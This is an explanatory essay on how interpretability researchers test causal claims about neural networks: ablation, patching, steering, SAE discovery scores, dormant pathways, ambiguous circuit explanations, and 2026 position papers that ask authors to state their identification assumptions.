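### Five tests in an artificial network

In an artificial network, researchers can separate excitation from inhibition without a voltage clamp by multiplying each input to a unit by its weight and adding up the positive and negative products separately. They can also change any activation and run the same input again. Everything else stays the same, including the part of the signal that would count as noise in a statistical model, so a single pair of runs gives the exact effect of the change for that input.

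There are five common ways to test a suspected driver:

- Reading the weights gives the sign and size of its direct connection to a unit.
- A gradient gives the change in a later signal per unit of change in the driver, for a very small change and a particular input.
- Ablation sets the driver to zero, or to its average over many inputs.
- Activation patching replaces its value on one input with its value on another.
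- Steering adds a chosen amount to it, usually along a direction in activation space.

These tests can disagree even in a tiny network. Suppose a driver Z inhibits a signal X directly but also excites it through a ReLU unit that becomes active when Z is above 1:

X = −0.5 Z + 2 ReLU(Z − 1).

Here is what each test gives for two inputs, one where Z is 2 and one where it is 0.5:

| Test | Input with Z = 2 | Input with Z = 0.5 |
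|---|---|---|
| Direct weight | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Change in X when Z is ablated to 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Change in X when Z is patched to 1 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
| Change in X when steering adds 1 to Z | +1.5 | +0.5 |

On the first input, every test except the direct weight indicates that Z raises X. For example, ablating Z lowers X. On the second input, the gradient and ablation indicate that Z lowers X, yet steering raises X because it moves Z past the ReLU's threshold. All the results are correct, but the methods measure different effects. Ablation measures what the driver's actual value contributed compared with zero, patching measures the effect of a difference between two inputs, and steering can show what happens at values the driver never reaches on its own.

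A null result can also have several explanations. Ablating a unit that is already at zero changes nothing, whatever its weights are. A driver's effects along different paths may cancel out, or another part of the network may compensate for its loss.

The tests require a researcher to know what to change. This is easy for an upstream unit. For an unlabelled property of the input, the researcher has to guess the property and write texts that differ only in that respect. For a feature in superposition, the researcher needs a direction, often taken from an SAE, and an error in that direction can reverse the result. Suppose a feature f1 raises an output by 0.1 and f2 lowers it by 1, and feature hedging has produced a latent with 0.24 parts of f2 to one part of f1. Steering along that latent changes the output by 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that f1 lowers the output.

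### From discovery scores to causal effects

Researchers usually choose which latents to test by scoring how well each latent's activity tracks a behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) asked whether such scores predict the effects of intervening on the latents.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, the language model Gemma-2-9B gave a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical importance score had selected 39 latents for this kind of task. Setting the one ranked 23rd to zero raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero changed the activations four times as much but barely changed the probability. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so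 it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

They call the quantity that matters the intervention attribution. If H is the network's list of activations, F(H) an output such as the log-probability of the answer, and Δ(H) the change an intervention makes, the attribution is the average of

Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H).

Multiplying the change by the gradient, ∇F(H), gives a first-order prediction of the effect. For example, if a latent has a coefficient of 5 and the output rises by 0.02 per unit along its direction, setting the coefficient to zero should lower the output by about 0.1.

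Guo and colleagues proved that activations and outputs recorded without any intervention generally don't identify the effect of steering on the output. Suppose a network has two activations, h1 and h2, and h2 is zero on every recorded input. The output functions h1, h1 + 5h2 and h1 − 5h2 all agree on the data. But steering by 0.6 along h1 and 0.8 along h2 changes the output by 0.6 under the first function, 4.6 under the second and −3.4 under the third. No discovery score calculated from the recordings can determine which function is right, or even whether steering raises or lowers the output.

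The theorem applies whenever an intervention moves the activations in a direction that the data don't cover. In the researchers' experiments, nearly all of the average steering change lay in such directions, but each group of prompts they analysed had at most eleven members, and eleven points can cover at most ten dimensions. A larger set of prompts would cover more. The theorem also treats the network's output function as unknown, but anyone with the weights can calculate its gradient, which resolves the ambiguity for small changes.

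Even where the data do cover the direction, a linear probe, which predicts the output from a latent by regression, can be badly wrong about an intervention. Guo and colleagues divide the discrepancy into three parts:

- The output may curve, so that the slope of a straight line through many prompts differs from the average local slope.
- Other features may vary with the latent. If two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and only the second affects the output, with weight 1, then regression on the first gives a slope of 0.8, but steering the first does nothing.
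- The size of the change may depend on the prompt. Suppose a latent has a coefficient of 2 on half the prompts, where the output falls by 1 per unit of the latent, and 0 on the rest, where the output would rise by 1 per unit. The average slope is zero, yet ablating the latent raises the output by 1 on average.

They then tested attributions and probes on eleven tasks, using four pairings of a language model with an SAE. The models came from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to measure effects. The change implied by a probe was typically tens to hundreds of times larger than the attribution. When ablating a single latent had some effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

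The probe reads only the last position in the prompt, so it predicts no change when a latent is active only at earlier positions. Such predictions probably account for many of its failures, so its worse-than-guessing result doesn't necessarily mean that it usually predicts the opposite sign.

Among latents that had passed the discovery test, the attribution was also better than the importance score or the probe at finding the one with the largest steering effect. The latents that track a behaviour most closely are therefore often not the ones that influence it most. The gradient's success is less surprising, since it comes from the same network the researchers then intervened on. But it is only a local prediction, and in the five-test example it gave the wrong sign for a steering step of 1 when Z was 0.5.

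### Dormant pathways and spurious alignments

Patching a direction can change the output exactly as expected even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues showed this in 2024, and Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, use it as a leading example of a causal claim with unstated assumptions.

A small network shows how it can happen. For each input x, three units have activations h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and the output is

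y = h3 + 2h2.

The network calculates its output through h3. The unit h1 carries the same information but has no effect on the output, while h2 could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose the component along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 is patched from an input with x = −1 into one with x = 1. The activations (h1, h2, h3) change from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1), and the output changes from 1 to −1, the same output the network gives for x = −1.

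The patch worked by activating the dormant h2, although it looks like a complete success. Patching h1 or h2 separately has no effect. If h2 had a weight of −2, the same patch would have raised the output to 3, and a researcher could have concluded that the property acts in the opposite direction to its real effect through h3. One warning sign is that the patched activations, (0, −1, 1), never occur on a normal input.

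This is also a risk in causal abstraction, where researchers propose a simple algorithm and look for parts of a network that play the role of the algorithm's variables. In one common version, they train a search to find a direction or subspace for each variable. They then swap each one's contents between inputs and count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. In the three-unit network, the search could find the direction between h1 and h2 and score perfectly. Lin and Liu warn that a high score may reflect a spurious alignment that the search has learned.

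### Several explanations of one network

Even complete access to a network may leave more than one explanation of how it works. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, that are each 0 or 1, and this output:

y = ½[ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)] + ½[ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)].

If we read y as "yes" when it is above 0.25, the network detects whether exactly one input is 1. Either bracket is enough for this, since each equals 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. We could explain the network as comparing the inputs, or as counting them and correcting for the case where both are 1. Removing either bracket alone leaves every answer unchanged, so a researcher who ablates them one at a time could conclude that neither matters, and would have to remove both to see that the network relied on them.

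In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for this kind of ambiguity in small networks that compute logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, several algorithms could align with the same network, and one algorithm could align with different parts of it. They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique for some purposes, as long as it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it.

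In the example above, the complete calculation is unambiguous because both brackets contribute to y. The ambiguity arises when we look for a smaller part that reproduces the answers. If we change one specified unit while the network processes one specified input, the effect also doesn't depend on which explanation we prefer.

### Proposals for stating causal claims

Two position papers from 2026 propose ways to avoid claiming more than an experiment supports. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers who make a causal claim to say so in the abstract and to name the strategy that identifies the effect. Researchers should also number their assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Lin and Liu take the idea from economics, where researchers routinely defend the assumptions behind a causal estimate.

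As evidence that this is needed, Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions. Eight relied at least partly on a measure of success, such as a large effect from ablation, without separately explaining why that measure identified the proposed mechanism. Two readers then checked a second sample of 30 papers and again found no such section. Between 19 and 26 of these papers, depending on how strictly the readers judged, seemed to substitute a measure of success for an argument.

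The larger sample is weak evidence because the readers saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they couldn't have found an assumptions section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The first sample is more informative about the papers' contents, but one person judged all ten, and the papers weren't randomly selected. Lin and Liu acknowledge that this sample can't show how common the problem is.

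The other proposal comes from Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Position*. They want researchers to match each claim to the right kind of evidence, using three levels that they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Kind of evidence | Question about refusal | What the answer supports |
|---|---|---|
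| Observational | Do these activations predict refusal? | One can read refusal from them |
| Interventional | Does changing them alter how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | Would a particular change have made the model refuse this request? | The change would have worked in this case |

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often present evidence from one level as if it supported a claim at a higher one. For example, an SAE gives observational evidence that a set of directions can reconstruct activations sparsely, which doesn't establish that those directions are the model's own concepts. An ablation shows that removing a circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that the circuit is the only mechanism or that it will matter on other prompts.

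They regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without carefully controlled examples, but this depends on the claim. A neuroscientist can't replay the same moment in a brain with one cell silenced, but a researcher can rerun a language model on the same prompt with one activation changed. If the claim is about that specific change, the second run gives the answer. A claim about what the model would have done if it had represented the request as dangerous is much harder to check, because researchers may not know which change to the activations corresponds to that.

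The level of evidence isn't enough by itself to identify a cause, either. Joshi and colleagues discuss a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some respects. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method can't separate them, however much data it gets. Likewise, an intervention that always changes two features at once can't separate their effects.

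One objection to both proposals is that interpretability is closer to engineering than to causal science. If steering a model along a direction reliably makes it refuse, it may not matter whether that direction is the model's own representation of refusal. Joshi and colleagues accept that practical success can be valuable, but say that causal assumptions help predict when it will carry over to new conditions. Lin and Liu would exempt papers that make only descriptive claims. That is reasonable, but authors could avoid the requirement by changing a few verbs and still leave readers with the same impression.

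Another concern is that interventions can require many experiments and people to judge the outputs, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. They expect identifiability results to offset some of this effort, because such results can show in advance which experiments are worth running.

Lin and Liu say researchers could keep whatever causal framework they prefer, in reply to the possible objection that it is too early to impose formal standards on a young field. To address the worry that authors will copy the same list of assumptions into every paper, they say reviewers should look for assumptions specific to the experiment. For example, researchers who claim that a latent raises the activity of two units could report how much they steered it, on which prompts, and whether the resulting activations occur naturally. They could also state that the claim would fail if the units responded equally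 to random directions of the same length.
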